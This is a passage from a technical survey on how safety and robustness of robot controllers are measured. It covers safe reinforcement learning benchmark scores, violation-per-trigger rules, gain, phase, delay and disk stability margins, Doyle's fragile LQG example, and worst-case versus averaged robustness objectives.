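The first two measures can rank the safety of controllers differently, as the results of Wagner and colleagues showed. Violations per second also depends on speed. If a slow robot takes 100 seconds to cross a room and a fast one takes 20, and each hits one chair, they have the same number of violations per crossing, but the fast robot has five times as many per second. A rate per second makes sense for a robot that patrols all day, but a robot with a fixed job can improve its score by standing still, which adds seconds without adding collisions.

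A rate also needs a rule for where one violation ends and the next begins. If a robot leans on a chair for half a second and the simulator checks for contact 20 times a second, that is one event but ten unsafe steps. Checking twice as often would double the number of unsafe steps even if the robot behaved identically. The share of time in violation would stay roughly the same, so it is easier to compare across simulators.

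### One set of controllers, several winners

Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods on CRAX for 500 million steps each. They used ten training runs per method on each task and level, and tested each final controller on 128 episodes.

Plain PPO, which ignores the safety cost, served as the reference. The seven safe methods take the cost into account. PPO-Cost subtracts it from the reward. PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID adjust its weight automatically, with PPO-PID designed to overshoot less. PPO-Sauté adds the remaining budget to the controller's observations. P3O increases a penalty while the controller is over budget. FOCOPS restricts each update to keep the expected cost in bounds, and CRPO alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost.

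Eight tasks at three levels make 24 settings. The summary gives each method two scores: the share of settings in which its average cost was under 25, and its number of "wins", meaning settings in which it earned the highest reward among methods with an average cost under 25. The last column, taken from the detailed results, gives each method's highest average cost in any setting.

| Method | Within budget | Wins | Highest average cost |
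|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 | 25.3 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 | 32.5 |
| PPO-PID | 79% | 1 | 26.5 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 | 29.0 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 | 36.3 |
| PPO-Cost | 50% | 1 | 418.0 |
| PPO-Sauté | 25% | 1 | 480.5 |
| plain PPO | 12% | 2 | 1,244.7 |

PPO-Lagrangian stays within budget in clearly the largest share of settings, but it has no more wins than plain PPO, and P3O has the most. Tomilin and colleagues themselves call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest methods and note that PPO-Lagrangian fails to reach high rewards.

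Scoring methods only by whether they pass or fail doesn't show how badly they fail. CRPO and PPO-Cost have similar scores, 58% and 50%, but CRPO's average cost never exceeded 37, while PPO-Cost's reached 418 on the hardest version of Push. P3O failed in seven settings, with average costs between 25.2 and 29.0. PPO-Lagrangian failed in one, with an average cost of 25.3.

The wins are just as sensitive to differences of a few units of cost. PPO-Lagrangian won the easiest version of Goal with a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS earned 37.2 there, but its cost of 25.1 was over budget. PPO-Lagrangian's other win was on the easiest version of Velocity, where CRPO earned a higher reward but was over budget with a cost of 29.0. If the same controllers had been scored against a limit of 30, PPO-Lagrangian would have had no wins, and P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO would have had six or seven each. PPO-Lagrangian,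 PPO-PID and P3O would all have been within the limit in every setting. Methods trained with a budget of 30 could rank differently, because they would have used up the extra allowance.

Neither score shows whether a safe controller did anything useful. At level 3 of Lift, P3O ranked first with a reward of 0.1, while plain PPO got 15.6 with a cost of 136. Every method that stayed within budget had essentially failed to walk. On Height and Pathway, two of the easiest tasks, even plain PPO stayed within budget, so the constraint made no difference and the comparison measured only reward.

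These results come from controllers that receive exact measurements of the robot's body, along with simulated range readings. When Tomilin and colleagues gave four of the methods camera images instead, no method learned a meaningful controller on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the methods earned less reward and had more trouble staying within budget. A safety score from a state-based task is therefore weak evidence about a robot that must find hazards with a camera.

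### Violations during training

The scores so far apply to the finished controller. To measure safety during training, Tomilin and colleagues define cumulative violation as

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\left(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\right)dt,$$

where $\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ training steps, $d$ is the budget, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that, averaged over the whole of training, the cost was above the budget by half the budget, or 12.5 when $d=25$.

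At level 1, none of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS ever exceeded the budget on Height or Pathway. On all the remaining tasks except Circle, P3O had the highest cumulative violation, and on Velocity its average overshoot was more than the entire budget. It also learned fastest on average. P3O, the method with the most wins, therefore had the worst safety record during training, which would matter when training on a real robot but hardly at all in simulation. PPO-PID overshot less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the budget, though it passed the final test less often.

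The formula counts only the cost above the budget, so a controller that breaks a limit on 24 steps of every training episode, at a cost of 1 each, has a cumulative violation of zero. A long, slight overshoot and a short, severe one also get the same score if their total excess is equal.

Belouadah and colleagues measure separately how often a method exceeds its cost budget and how long it takes to recover. They divide training into epochs of 20,000 steps and compute the average episode cost in each. Violation frequency is the share of epochs in which that average is over budget, excluding the first 30% of training. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of an overshoot until the average is back within budget. A third score, reward preservation, divides the reward after recovery by the reward before it, so a value of 1 means that the method lost no reward by recovering.

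They introduced these scores together with a new method, CSPO, which corrects the controller more strongly where a change in its settings has little effect on safety cost and more gently where it has a large effect. In their comparison of six methods, CSPO recovered fastest on six of nine tasks. The fastest to recover was not always the one with the fewest violations:

| Task | Fastest recovery | Fewest violations |
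|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (speed limit) | APPO: 4.2 epochs, 135 violations | CUP: 6.3 epochs, 36 violations |
| HalfCheetah (speed limit) | APPO: 3.2 epochs, 84 violations | CSPO: 8.2 epochs, 40 violations |
| Point Button (navigation) | CSPO: 3.7 epochs, 104 violations | PPO-Lagrangian: 5.1 epochs, 83 violations |

The Humanoid gap is large compared with the spread between training runs, but the Point Button gap is not and could be due to chance. A long recovery can also mean that a method had few but long-lasting overshoots, so reports of time to safety should include the number of violations.

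Reward preservation distinguishes the methods less well, because nearly all of them scored close to 1 on most tasks. The ratio also becomes unreliable when rewards are near zero or negative, as they were for several methods on Car Button. For example, a fall in reward from −1 to −2 gives a ratio of 2, which looks like an improvement.

All three scores are based on averages over an epoch. If a Safety-Gymnasium episode lasts 1,000 steps, an epoch contains 20 episodes, so the epoch can stay within budget even if one episode is disastrous and the other 19 are clean. The scores are based on the average-cost definition of safety in a constrained Markov decision process, which has the same weakness.

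### Safety gained per unit of reward lost

Another approach combines safety and reward in a single number. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, compare each method with an unconstrained one and compute

$$\rho=\frac{\text{percentage reduction in safety cost}}{\text{percentage reduction in reward}}.$$

A method that halves the safety cost and loses a quarter of the reward has $\rho=2$. Because averages can hide unstable training, a second, cautious version of $\rho$ adds one standard deviation to every average cost and subtracts one from every average reward before taking the ratio.

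Their methods have to infer what is unsafe from 40 demonstrations by a person who steered the robot with a keyboard. The learning program sees the task reward but never the safety cost. On Car Button, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simulated car has to press buttons among hazards, the unconstrained method had a reward of 19.5 and a cost of 299. Three of the demonstration-based methods did as follows:

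| Method | Reward | Cost | $\rho$ | Cautious $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | −3.8 | 70 | 0.64 | **0.39** |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.1 | 98 | **0.68** | 0.34 |
| VICRL | −14.1 | **35** | 0.51 | 0.32 |

VICRL has the lowest cost, SAC-GAIL the best ratio on averages, and SafeQIL the best cautious ratio. Papadopoulos and Vouros choose SafeQIL, their own method, as the winner because it is less unstable. But with three training runs per method and cost standard deviations of 73 for SafeQIL and 82 for SAC-GAIL, the data don't clearly show which of the two is better. All three methods would exceed a cost budget of 25. The human demonstrator had a cost of zero and a reward of 14.1.

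The ratio can also rank a method that barely improves safety above one that greatly improves it. A method that cuts the cost by 5% and loses 1% of the reward scores 5, while one that cuts the cost by 99% and loses half the reward scores about 2. Something similar happened on Car Push, where a version of the method ICRL scored 1.16 with a cost of 179 and SafeQIL scored 0.54 with a cost of 57. The unconstrained method's reward on that task was only 1.5, so a small absolute loss of reward became a large percentage. VICRL's reward fell to −9.1, which counts as a loss of 703%.

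### Hardware limits and early warning

Simulated hazards are a proxy for damage, whereas an earlier benchmark, *ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), measured the strain on real machines directly. It introduced two inexpensive robots for learning by trial and error: D'Claw, a three-fingered hand with nine joints, and D'Kitty, a four-legged walker with twelve. The parts cost about $3,500 for D'Claw and $4,200 for D'Kitty, and the robots had trained for more than 14,000 hours by publication.

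Ahn and colleagues argued that average reward ignores wear, energy use and the risk of breaking the robot. They pointed to the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where many robots failed at their tasks because their designers had given safety too little weight. *ROBEL* therefore reports hardware safety separately from task success. It counts separately how often the robot exceeds its joint, speed and motor current limits during a run.

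Listing each type of violation separately shows engineers which part is at risk, and nobody has to decide how many electrical-current violations are as bad as one joint violation. It also makes controllers harder to rank, because one can be better on joints and worse on current. Most later suites, including CRAX, instead combine the violations into one cost per task. This makes ranking simple, but the weights in the sum depend on someone's judgement about relative harm.

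Counters and costs both record a violation only after it happens. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, object that expected cost measures safety only in aggregate and does not show whether the current state is leading toward a violation. The signal also becomes sparser as controllers improve, because violations become rare and a learning algorithm has little to learn from.

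Hao and colleagues build on a measure of how soon a controller will break a limit. If the first violation comes after $N$ steps, the score in the current state is $\gamma^N$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The score is 1 if the robot is breaking a limit now, 0 if it never will, and in between if it will break one later. With $\gamma=0.99$, the braking robot that can no longer stop before the wall and has about 27 steps left scores $0.99^{27}\approx0.76$, although its safety cost is still zero. They extend the measure to several constraints and to violations of different severity, and use it to train controllers. In practice a neural network has to estimate the score, so a benchmark that used it would also have to check the estimate.

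### Rules about order and timing

In household tasks, whether an action is safe often depends on what the robot did earlier. Touching a clean bowl is harmless unless the gripper has just touched raw chicken. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) scores such behaviour with rules in temporal logic, the formal language that El Mabsout used for the oven. A robot must hold an object stably until releasing it, and the released object must come to rest. After touching raw food, the gripper must be sanitised before it grasps ready-to-eat food. The robot may reach into a drawer only when the drawer is fully open.

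A program checks these rules 20 times per simulated second. Each rule has a trigger, such as the start of a grasp, after which the program checks whether the robot keeps or breaks the rule. After a violation, it resumes checking once the robot recovers, so it can record several violations in one run. The rule "must eventually come to rest" has a five-second deadline, because otherwise the program could not record a violation until the run ended. If a run ends while the robot is still holding an object properly, the program does not count this as a failure to release it.

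Huang and colleagues applied the rules to seven robot foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on data from many tasks. Most of them turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The team tested five of the models on 50 kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa365 simulator and all seven on 40 tabletop tasks in the LIBERO simulator, with 50 runs per task.

On the kitchen tasks, each model broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its runs, compared with 3% to 27% on the tabletop tasks. Failed runs were riskier, but successful runs also contained violations, which a success rate alone would not show. In tasks that involved plating and serving food, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per trigger, compared with 0.06 for all runs.

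### Correcting for exposure

A robot that freezes before it touches anything breaks no rules, while one that gets further with the task may grasp more objects and open more doors, and so have more chances to break one. Suppose that robots A and B each do 100 runs and never drop more than one object per run. Robot A makes 1,000 grasps and drops 20 objects, while robot B makes 100 grasps and drops 10. Robot A has a violation in 20% of its runs and robot B in 10%, but robot A drops an object in only 2% of its grasps and robot B in 10%.

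Huang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of violations by the number of triggers. For a rule $\varphi$,

$$\text{violations per trigger}=\frac{V_\varphi}{N_\varphi},$$

where $N_\varphi$ is how often the rule came into play and $V_\varphi$ how often the robot broke it. They also divide the number of unsafe time steps by $N_\varphi$, to measure how long violations last.

The results were mixed on whether more capable models meet more hazards. Across both simulators, models with higher success rates triggered rules fewer times per run, because failing robots retry, lose their grip and bump into things. But the more capable models triggered a larger share of the rules that the task involved, because they got far enough to meet kinds of hazard that failing robots never reached.

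On both sets of tasks, the corrected score, violations per trigger, ranked the models in the same order as the share of runs with any violation. On the tabletop tasks, more successful models were also safer by both scores, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations per trigger. On the kitchen tasks the correlation was +0.66, which would mean that more successful models were less safe. This reversal, which Huang and colleagues emphasize, is based on five models and is not statistically significant.

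The correction is more informative for comparing tasks and versions of one model. From the shortest kitchen tasks to the longest, the share of runs with a violation rose from 12% to 60%, while violations per trigger rose from about 0.03 to 0.075. Longer tasks gave the models more chances to commit a violation, and the models were also more likely to commit one at each chance. Huang and colleagues also compared three existing versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 that differed only in their training. Success rose from 18% to 55%, while the number of triggers and the number of periods in violation both fell by 26%. Violations per trigger therefore stayed at about 0.05, which means the better-trained versions ran into fewer hazardous situations but were no safer in each one.

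Violations per trigger can exceed one, so it is not a probability. The rule on contaminated food produced between 1.15 and 1.96 violations per trigger, because one contact with raw food can lead to several violations before the gripper is clean. The trigger for the collision rule is an unwanted contact, so a clumsy robot that brushes against many things without lasting contact increases its number of triggers and can improve its score. In the GR00T test, collisions and the checks at the start of an action made up 88% of all triggers, so a single figure for all rules is a poor measure of rarer hazards such as spilling or dropping.

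Every score of this kind depends on the program that detects violations. In the kitchen simulator, Huang and colleagues' program flagged 0.7% of checks on human demonstrations and 6.6% on the models. A person reviewed all 81 violations it found in the demonstrations from both simulators and agreed with every one. The same person reviewed only 19 cases that the program had passed, so the review is much better evidence against false alarms than against missed violations. The program also reads exact positions and contacts from the simulator. On a real robot, it would have to estimate them from cameras and force sensors, and errors in those estimates would cause errors in the safety score.

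## Robustness as a stability margin

A benchmark score describes a controller on the simulated or real robot that researchers tested. It leaves open how different another robot could be before the same controller fails. Control engineers have measured this tolerance for decades, using the idea of robust stability. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, give the usual definition: a controller is robustly stable if it stabilises every system in a stated set. In symbols,

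$$\text{the loop formed by } P \text{ and } K \text{ is stable for every } P\in\mathcal{P},$$

where $K$ is the controller and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set, typically the nominal model and variations on it. For example, a drone carrying a payload of half its own mass accelerates only two-thirds as much for the same change in thrust. The controller is robust to that payload if $\mathcal{P}$ includes the loaded drone. A stability margin is the size of the largest set, of a given shape, that the controller can stabilise.

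"Robust" has other meanings in reinforcement learning. Pang and Jiang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use it to describe a learning algorithm that gets close to the best controller despite errors in its estimates. Work on domain randomisation and robust Markov decision processes mostly concerns how much reward a controller keeps when conditions change.

### Gain, phase and delay

The classical margins apply to linear systems, which turn a steady sine wave into another of the same frequency, scaled and shifted in time. Engineers write $L(j\omega)$ for the combined effect of controller and robot on a wave of frequency $\omega$. It is a complex number whose magnitude is the gain (the factor by which the wave's size changes) and whose angle is the phase (the time shift expressed as an angle). Feedback subtracts the returning wave from the original. If $L(j\omega)=-1$, the wave returns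 at its original size but upside down, so subtracting it reinforces the original and the oscillation sustains itself. The margins measure how far $L(j\omega)$ is from $-1$.

| Margin | Definition | What can use it up |
|---|---|---|
| gain margin | range of factors $m$ by which the loop's gain can be multiplied before it becomes unstable | worn motors, a low battery, a heavier payload |
| phase margin | largest phase shift, at unchanged gain, before the loop becomes unstable | slow motors, filters, flexible parts |
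| delay margin | longest extra delay before the loop becomes unstable | slow computation, camera or radio lag |

A delay of $\tau$ seconds shifts a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $\omega\tau$ radians. In a simple loop, the delay margin is therefore the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency at which the loop's gain is 1.

Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, work through the loop

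$$L(s)=\frac{25}{s^3+10s^2+10s+10}.$$

The loop stays stable until its gain is 3.6 times the nominal value. Its phase margin is 29.1° at a frequency of 1.78 radians per second, which gives a delay margin of about 0.29 seconds. A loop with the same phase margin that reacts ten times as fast would tolerate only 0.029 seconds of added delay. Engineers typically require a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of about two in either direction, which this loop meets, and a phase margin of 45°, which it does not.

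### Changing gain and phase together

Real robots differ from their models in gain and phase at once, and a loop can tolerate a large change in either alone but only a small change in both. The disk margin covers combined changes. In its symmetric form, it is the largest $\alpha$ for which the loop stays stable when multiplied by any complex number in the set

$$\left\{\frac{2+\delta}{2-\delta}\;:\;\delta\in\mathbb{C},\ |\delta|<\alpha\right\}.$$

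For the loop above, $\alpha$ is 0.46. This guarantees stability for any gain between 0.63 and 1.59 times nominal, or any phase shift up to 25.8°, and for combinations of the two inside the disk. The upper gain limit of 1.59 is well below the true limit of 3.6, but the guarantee also covers cases that the classical margins miss. Seiler and colleagues calculate that a 23% increase in gain combined with a 23° lag is just enough to destabilise the loop.

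The difference matters more when a computer designs the controller. Seiler and colleagues give an example of a loop with a phase margin of 45° and a gain range of 0.2 to 2.1 that becomes unstable after a small simultaneous change in gain and phase. Hand-designed controllers were usually too simple to have this problem. An optimiser that searches a rich class of controllers, such as neural networks, can improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile. Similarly, testing one motor at a time can be misleading because several motors may weaken together.

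### The worst-case disturbance

Margins describe errors inside the loop. For pushes and noise from outside, control engineers use the largest amplification over all frequencies, known as the $H_\infty$ norm:

$$\|G\|_\infty=\max_\omega|G(j\omega)|.$$

Suppose $G$ maps the force of a gust, in newtons, to the displacement of a hovering drone, in metres. If the norm is 0.2, a gust that varies as a sine wave with a peak of 1 newton eventually moves the drone at most 0.2 metres to either side of its hover position, whatever the gust's frequency. The average displacement over random gusts could be much smaller if few of them had the worst frequency.

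The same norm gives the disk margin. With $S=1/(1+L)$, which describes how the loop amplifies or suppresses disturbances, the symmetric disk margin is

$$\alpha_{\max}=\frac{1}{\left\|S-\tfrac12\right\|_\infty}.$$

In the example the norm is 2.18, and $1/2.18$ is 0.46. A loop that strongly amplifies disturbances at some frequency is therefore close to instability.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

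A controller that is optimal for its model can be very robust or extremely fragile, depending on what it can measure. The LQR, which measures the full state, is robust. It stays stable if the gain of any one motor is multiplied by any number above one half, and it has a phase margin of at least 60°. These guarantees hold for continuous control. A digital controller loses part of them, but less if it samples faster.

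Most robots cannot measure their full state, so engineers usually estimate the missing part with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's predictions with noisy measurements. An LQR that uses these estimates is called a linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller. It is optimal for linear systems with Gaussian noise, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

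Doyle's counterexample has two states and one command:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+m\,u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

The controller sees only $y$, a noisy measurement of $x_1$. The disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$, the measurement noise $v$ has intensity 1, and the objective charges $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$ at each moment. The motor gain $m$ is nominally 1, and the Kalman filter assumes exactly that value. The optimal controller is

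$$u=-f(\hat x_1+\hat x_2),\quad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},$$

where the hats mark estimates. The filter corrects both estimates by $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$ times the error in its prediction of $y$.

The loop is stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive. Here the polynomial is

$$(s-1)^2\left(s^2+(d+f-2)s+1+df\right)+m\,df\,(2s-1).$$

Multiplying it out gives a constant term of $1+(1-m)df$ and a linear coefficient of $d+f-4+2(m-1)df$. The constant term is positive only if

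$$m<1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

With $q=\sigma=1{,}000$, both $f$ and $d$ are about 33.7, so $df$ is about 1,135 and a 0.09% rise in motor gain makes the loop unstable. A 2.8% fall also makes the loop unstable, because the linear coefficient becomes negative. Raising $q$ and $\sigma$ further makes both tolerances arbitrarily small. Lowering them helps little, because $f$ and $d$ are always greater than 4, so no choice of weights keeps the loop stable after a 6.25% rise in gain.

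If the controller can measure the full state, the same feedback rule keeps the loop stable for every $m>2/f$. For $q=1{,}000$, the motor could lose 94% of its strength, or gain any amount, without destabilising the loop. The feedback rule and the robot are the same in both cases, so the fragility comes from acting on estimates of the state. The comparison is also relevant to MPC, because most of its stability proofs assume that the controller can measure every state.

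However, a controller with large gain and phase margins can still have a small delay margin. The full-state regulator with $q=1{,}000$ has a phase margin of 87° but tolerates a delay of about 45 milliseconds. Raising $q$ to one million increases the phase margin to nearly 90° but cuts the delay margin to 1.6 milliseconds, far less than the 20-millisecond step of a controller that issues 50 commands a second.

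### Reinforcement learning on Doyle's problem

An LQG problem is also a reinforcement learning problem in which part of the state is hidden, so Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, could test whether a learned controller would be equally fragile. They converted Doyle's example to time steps of 0.1 seconds and searched for a controller with four adjustable parameters, taking 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random starting points.

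| Controller | Objective (lower is better) | Stable range of motor gain | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070° |
| learned | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331° |

The learned controller performed about 8% worse than the optimal one and was slightly less fragile, but a 1.1% rise in motor gain would still destabilise it. The reward did not penalise sensitivity to model errors, so the search did not select against it. Such a controller could work in simulation but fail on hardware, or work on one robot but fail on another from the same production line.

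A second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, gave a similar result. The learned controllers had a simpler form than the LQG optimum, so they could not match it exactly, but in 25 training runs they came within about 20% of the optimal objective. Controllers with nearly equal rewards had very different disk margins. The most fragile controller's margin guaranteed stability only for gain changes of up to about 1.3%, while the most robust controller tolerated changes of about 30%.

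Training with more disturbance noise makes the margins smaller on Doyle's example, because a larger $\sigma$ increases $d$ and shrinks $1/(df)$. An error in motor gain changes the loop itself, which noise from outside the loop does not do. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the controller's command by a random factor between $1-b$ and $1+b$ during training, for values of $b$ from 0.1 to 0.4. In both examples, larger values of $b$ gave larger disk margins and worse performance on the nominal model. The designer can use $b$ to trade performance for robustness, although a given $b$ does not guarantee a particular margin.

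These experiments isolate the effect of the objective. Venkataraman and Seiler used linear controllers and, to save computing time, calculated the expected reward and its gradient exactly from the model instead of estimating them from simulated episodes. The results show that maximising reward can produce tiny margins, but not how often training a neural network with PPO does so.

### Measuring a margin by experiment

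The formulas for the classical margins assume a linear controller, and a neural network is nonlinear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) points out that replacing the controller with the network does not give a valid linear margin. An engineer can calculate margins for a linear approximation of the network near a resting point, but these hold only for small movements around that point.

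Another way to measure a stability margin is to add gain or delay until the robot fails. Turchetta and colleagues multiply each command by a factor to test gain, or compute it from an old measurement to test delay, and check whether the robot stays near its resting point. They find the delay margin by binary search, which needs about $\log_2 n$ experiments to choose among $n$ possible delays. The search is reliable only if every delay longer than a destabilising one also destabilises the robot.

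Turchetta and colleagues used a Furuta pendulum, a relative of the cart-pole in which a rotating arm replaces the cart. Each run started near the upright position and lasted five seconds. A run counted as stable if the arm stayed within 8° and the pendulum within 4° of their targets throughout the final second, and a setting passed only if five runs in a row were stable. They used these tests in training to search for controllers with both a high reward and a large margin. They trained five controllers with each method in simulation and tested each controller five times on the real pendulum, counting a lean of more than 20° as a failure.

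| Test on the real pendulum | Trained on reward only | Reward and delay margin | Reward and lower gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 80% failed | 32% | 0% |
| noise on motor voltage | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| noise on angle readings | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 grams added | 100% | 84% | 0% |

The controllers trained for gain margin never failed, even with noise or extra weight that was absent from training. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the gain margin worked better than the delay margin because experimental measurements of it are less noisy. The 25 runs in each cell come from only five controllers, so a failure rate of 80% could mean that four of the five controllers failed every time.

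The method does not bound the error of the measured margin, and a five-second run can miss slow drift. Some controllers that seemed stable in training failed in longer simulations. The controllers were linear, with four adjustable numbers, although the test would work for any controller.

Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, applied a similar test to a neural network that adjusts the settings of a conventional autopilot. In simulations at three altitudes, they increased the gain before the actuator until the loop became unstable, then did the same with a delay. To convert the delay to a phase margin, they multiplied it by the frequency of the resulting oscillation and by 360°. For example, a delay of 0.0625 seconds that caused an oscillation at 2 cycles per second would give a phase margin of 45°. The autopilot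 met the usual requirements of a 6-decibel gain margin and a 45° phase margin.

### Training a network with a guaranteed margin

A proof can cover a whole set of delays, gains and starting states, while an experiment tests only some of them. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, train a network that provably has a chosen disk margin. Common activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions inside a network, always give an output between zero and their input, and the proof treats each one as an unknown function with that property. This turns the network into a linear system connected to bounded unknowns, and the proof can treat errors in the robot's model as more unknowns of the same kind.

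A computer searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function $x^\top X x$ that never increases, however the unknowns vary within their bounds. This condition is a matrix inequality, which standard software can check. Training alternates between PPO updates that raise the reward and checks of the inequality. When an update violates the inequality, the algorithm replaces the network with a nearby one that satisfies it.

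Junnarkar and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod, with a required disk margin of 0.353. That guarantees stability for motor gains between 0.70 and 1.43 times nominal, or for phase shifts up to 20°, well below the usual margins of 6 decibels and 45°. Out of a maximum reward of 4,000, unconstrained networks earned about 3,000, the network with the guarantee about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee about 1,500. On this task, requiring the margin reduced the network's reward by about a quarter, but the network still earned about 50% more than the linear controller. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

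Junnarkar and colleagues proved the margin for a linear model with a rigid rod and no force limit, but in the simulation the rod bends and the force is limited to 20 newtons. The guarantee therefore holds for the simulated machine only if the difference between the model and the simulation fits inside the disk. The proof is also conservative because it covers every activation function within the bounds, not just the one used, so a network that fails the check may still be stable.

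Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, reduce this conservatism by analysing the network and the pendulum's nonlinear equations directly. Their pendulum's motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. They proved that the controller stabilises the pendulum for any motor gain within 25% of nominal, from a region of starting angles and speeds about ten times as large as matrix inequalities alone could certify. The region has the same area as a rectangle from −1 to 1 radian and −2 to 2 radians per second. For a network with only eight nodes, the calculation took almost two hours, compared with about two seconds for the older method.

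They also proved a limit of 100 on the worst-case disturbance gain, over a region up to 78 times as large as before. This limit is loose. If a disturbance stays at its maximum of 0.075 newton-metres, the limit allows a long-run deviation of 7.5, which combines angle in radians and speed in radians per second. For comparison, a full turn is only 6.3 radians. Judging a certificate therefore requires both its region and its numerical limit, since either may be too weak to be useful.

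### How far margins can serve as a common measure

The main objection to margins is that they describe only small movements around one operating point. A hovering drone has such a point, but a walking robot is always moving, and its equations change whenever a foot touches or leaves the floor. A robot arm's equations also change when it picks up an object. An engineer can still test a camera-based controller by delaying the images or scaling the commands, but the resulting margins don't cover glare or unfamiliar objects, which are neither delays nor changes in gain. A new task also changes the operating point, and each operating point needs its own margin.

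A stable robot can still break its safety limits. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) studies safety filters, which correct a controller's commands to keep the robot in a safe set. In its analysis, increasing the gain by any amount preserves safety, but decreasing it at all does not. The range of gains that preserves stability can be different. A weakened motor, which lowers the gain, could therefore make the robot unsafe even if the control loop remains stable.

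An advantage of margins is that they are comparable across designs. A delay margin of 30 milliseconds means the same for an LQR, an MPC controller and a neural network, even if their designers used different objectives and models. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) proposes gain and delay margins as common tests for traditional and machine-learning controllers, because an engineer can add gain or delay to any loop. It suggests a minimum delay margin of about 10% of the time the system takes to respond to a new target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) also includes both margins among its criteria.

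Anyone making such a comparison has to specify where in the loop the gain or delay is added. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR-based flight controller with one designed by backstepping, a nonlinear method. The LQR-based design tolerates any increase in gain at the actuators. When the gain is added to the yaw-rate measurement instead, the limit is 32 decibels, a factor of about 40. The two designs had equally large margins on the aircraft model tested, but only the LQR-based design guarantees them at every flight condition.

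Gain and delay margins measured in the same way are a sound basis for comparing learned and traditional controllers on hovering, balancing and slow tracking. Turchetta and colleagues note that their experimental definition extends to any task with a clear success or failure, so one could also measure the delay at which a walking robot starts to fall. That delay would be comparable between controllers only if the tests used the same starting states, pass mark and number of runs.

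## Robustness as performance under disturbance

Reinforcement learning researchers usually measure robustness by altering the robot, its sensors or its surroundings and recording how much reward the controller still earns. A stability margin, by contrast, measures how far the robot can change before its controller fails, but not how well the controller works until then. Measuring reward works for any task that has one, including walking and grasping, but the score depends on which alterations the researchers choose and how they combine the results.

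### Worst case, average and adversary

Let $V_p(\pi)$ be the expected return of controller $\pi$ on a robot with dynamics $p$. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of dynamics the controller should handle, such as those of all drones whose mass is within 20% of the nominal value. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to turn these returns into an objective.

A robust Markov decision process is one whose dynamics can be any member of $\mathcal{P}$. The controller's score is its return in the worst case:

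$$V_{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}V_p(\pi).$$

Domain randomisation trains a controller on simulated robots drawn at random from $\mathcal{P}$, with a new one for each episode. The matching score is an average over the distribution $D$ of robots, which is usually uniform:

$$V_{\text{avg}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim D}\left[V_p(\pi)\right].$$

Adversarial training adds a second learning program, the adversary, which tries to reduce the controller's reward. An adversary $\nu$ can choose new dynamics at every step, after seeing the state and the command. The score is the return against the most harmful one:

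$$V_{\text{adv}}(\pi)=\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\gamma^k r_k\ \middle|\ u_k=\pi(x_k),\ p_k=\nu(x_k,u_k)\in\mathcal{P}\right].$$

For every controller, $V_{\text{adv}}\le V_{\text{worst}}\le V_{\text{avg}}$. The first inequality holds because an adversary can always pick the worst robot and keep it, and the second holds because a minimum cannot exceed an average. The average equals the worst case only if the controller earns the same return on almost every robot in the set.

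The worst case and the adversary lead to the same best return if $\mathcal{P}$ is "rectangular", meaning that the dynamics in one state put no limit on the dynamics in another. A drone has the same mass whether it is climbing or hovering, so physical parameters break this condition and the two returns can differ. For example, a playground swing of any fixed length gradually comes to rest, but a rider who stands and squats at the right moments changes its effective length and swings higher. Similarly, a controller might cope with every fixed mass but fail if the mass changed in rhythm with the robot's movement. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) scores the same controllers on the static average, the static worst case and a worst case that limits how fast the parameters can change.

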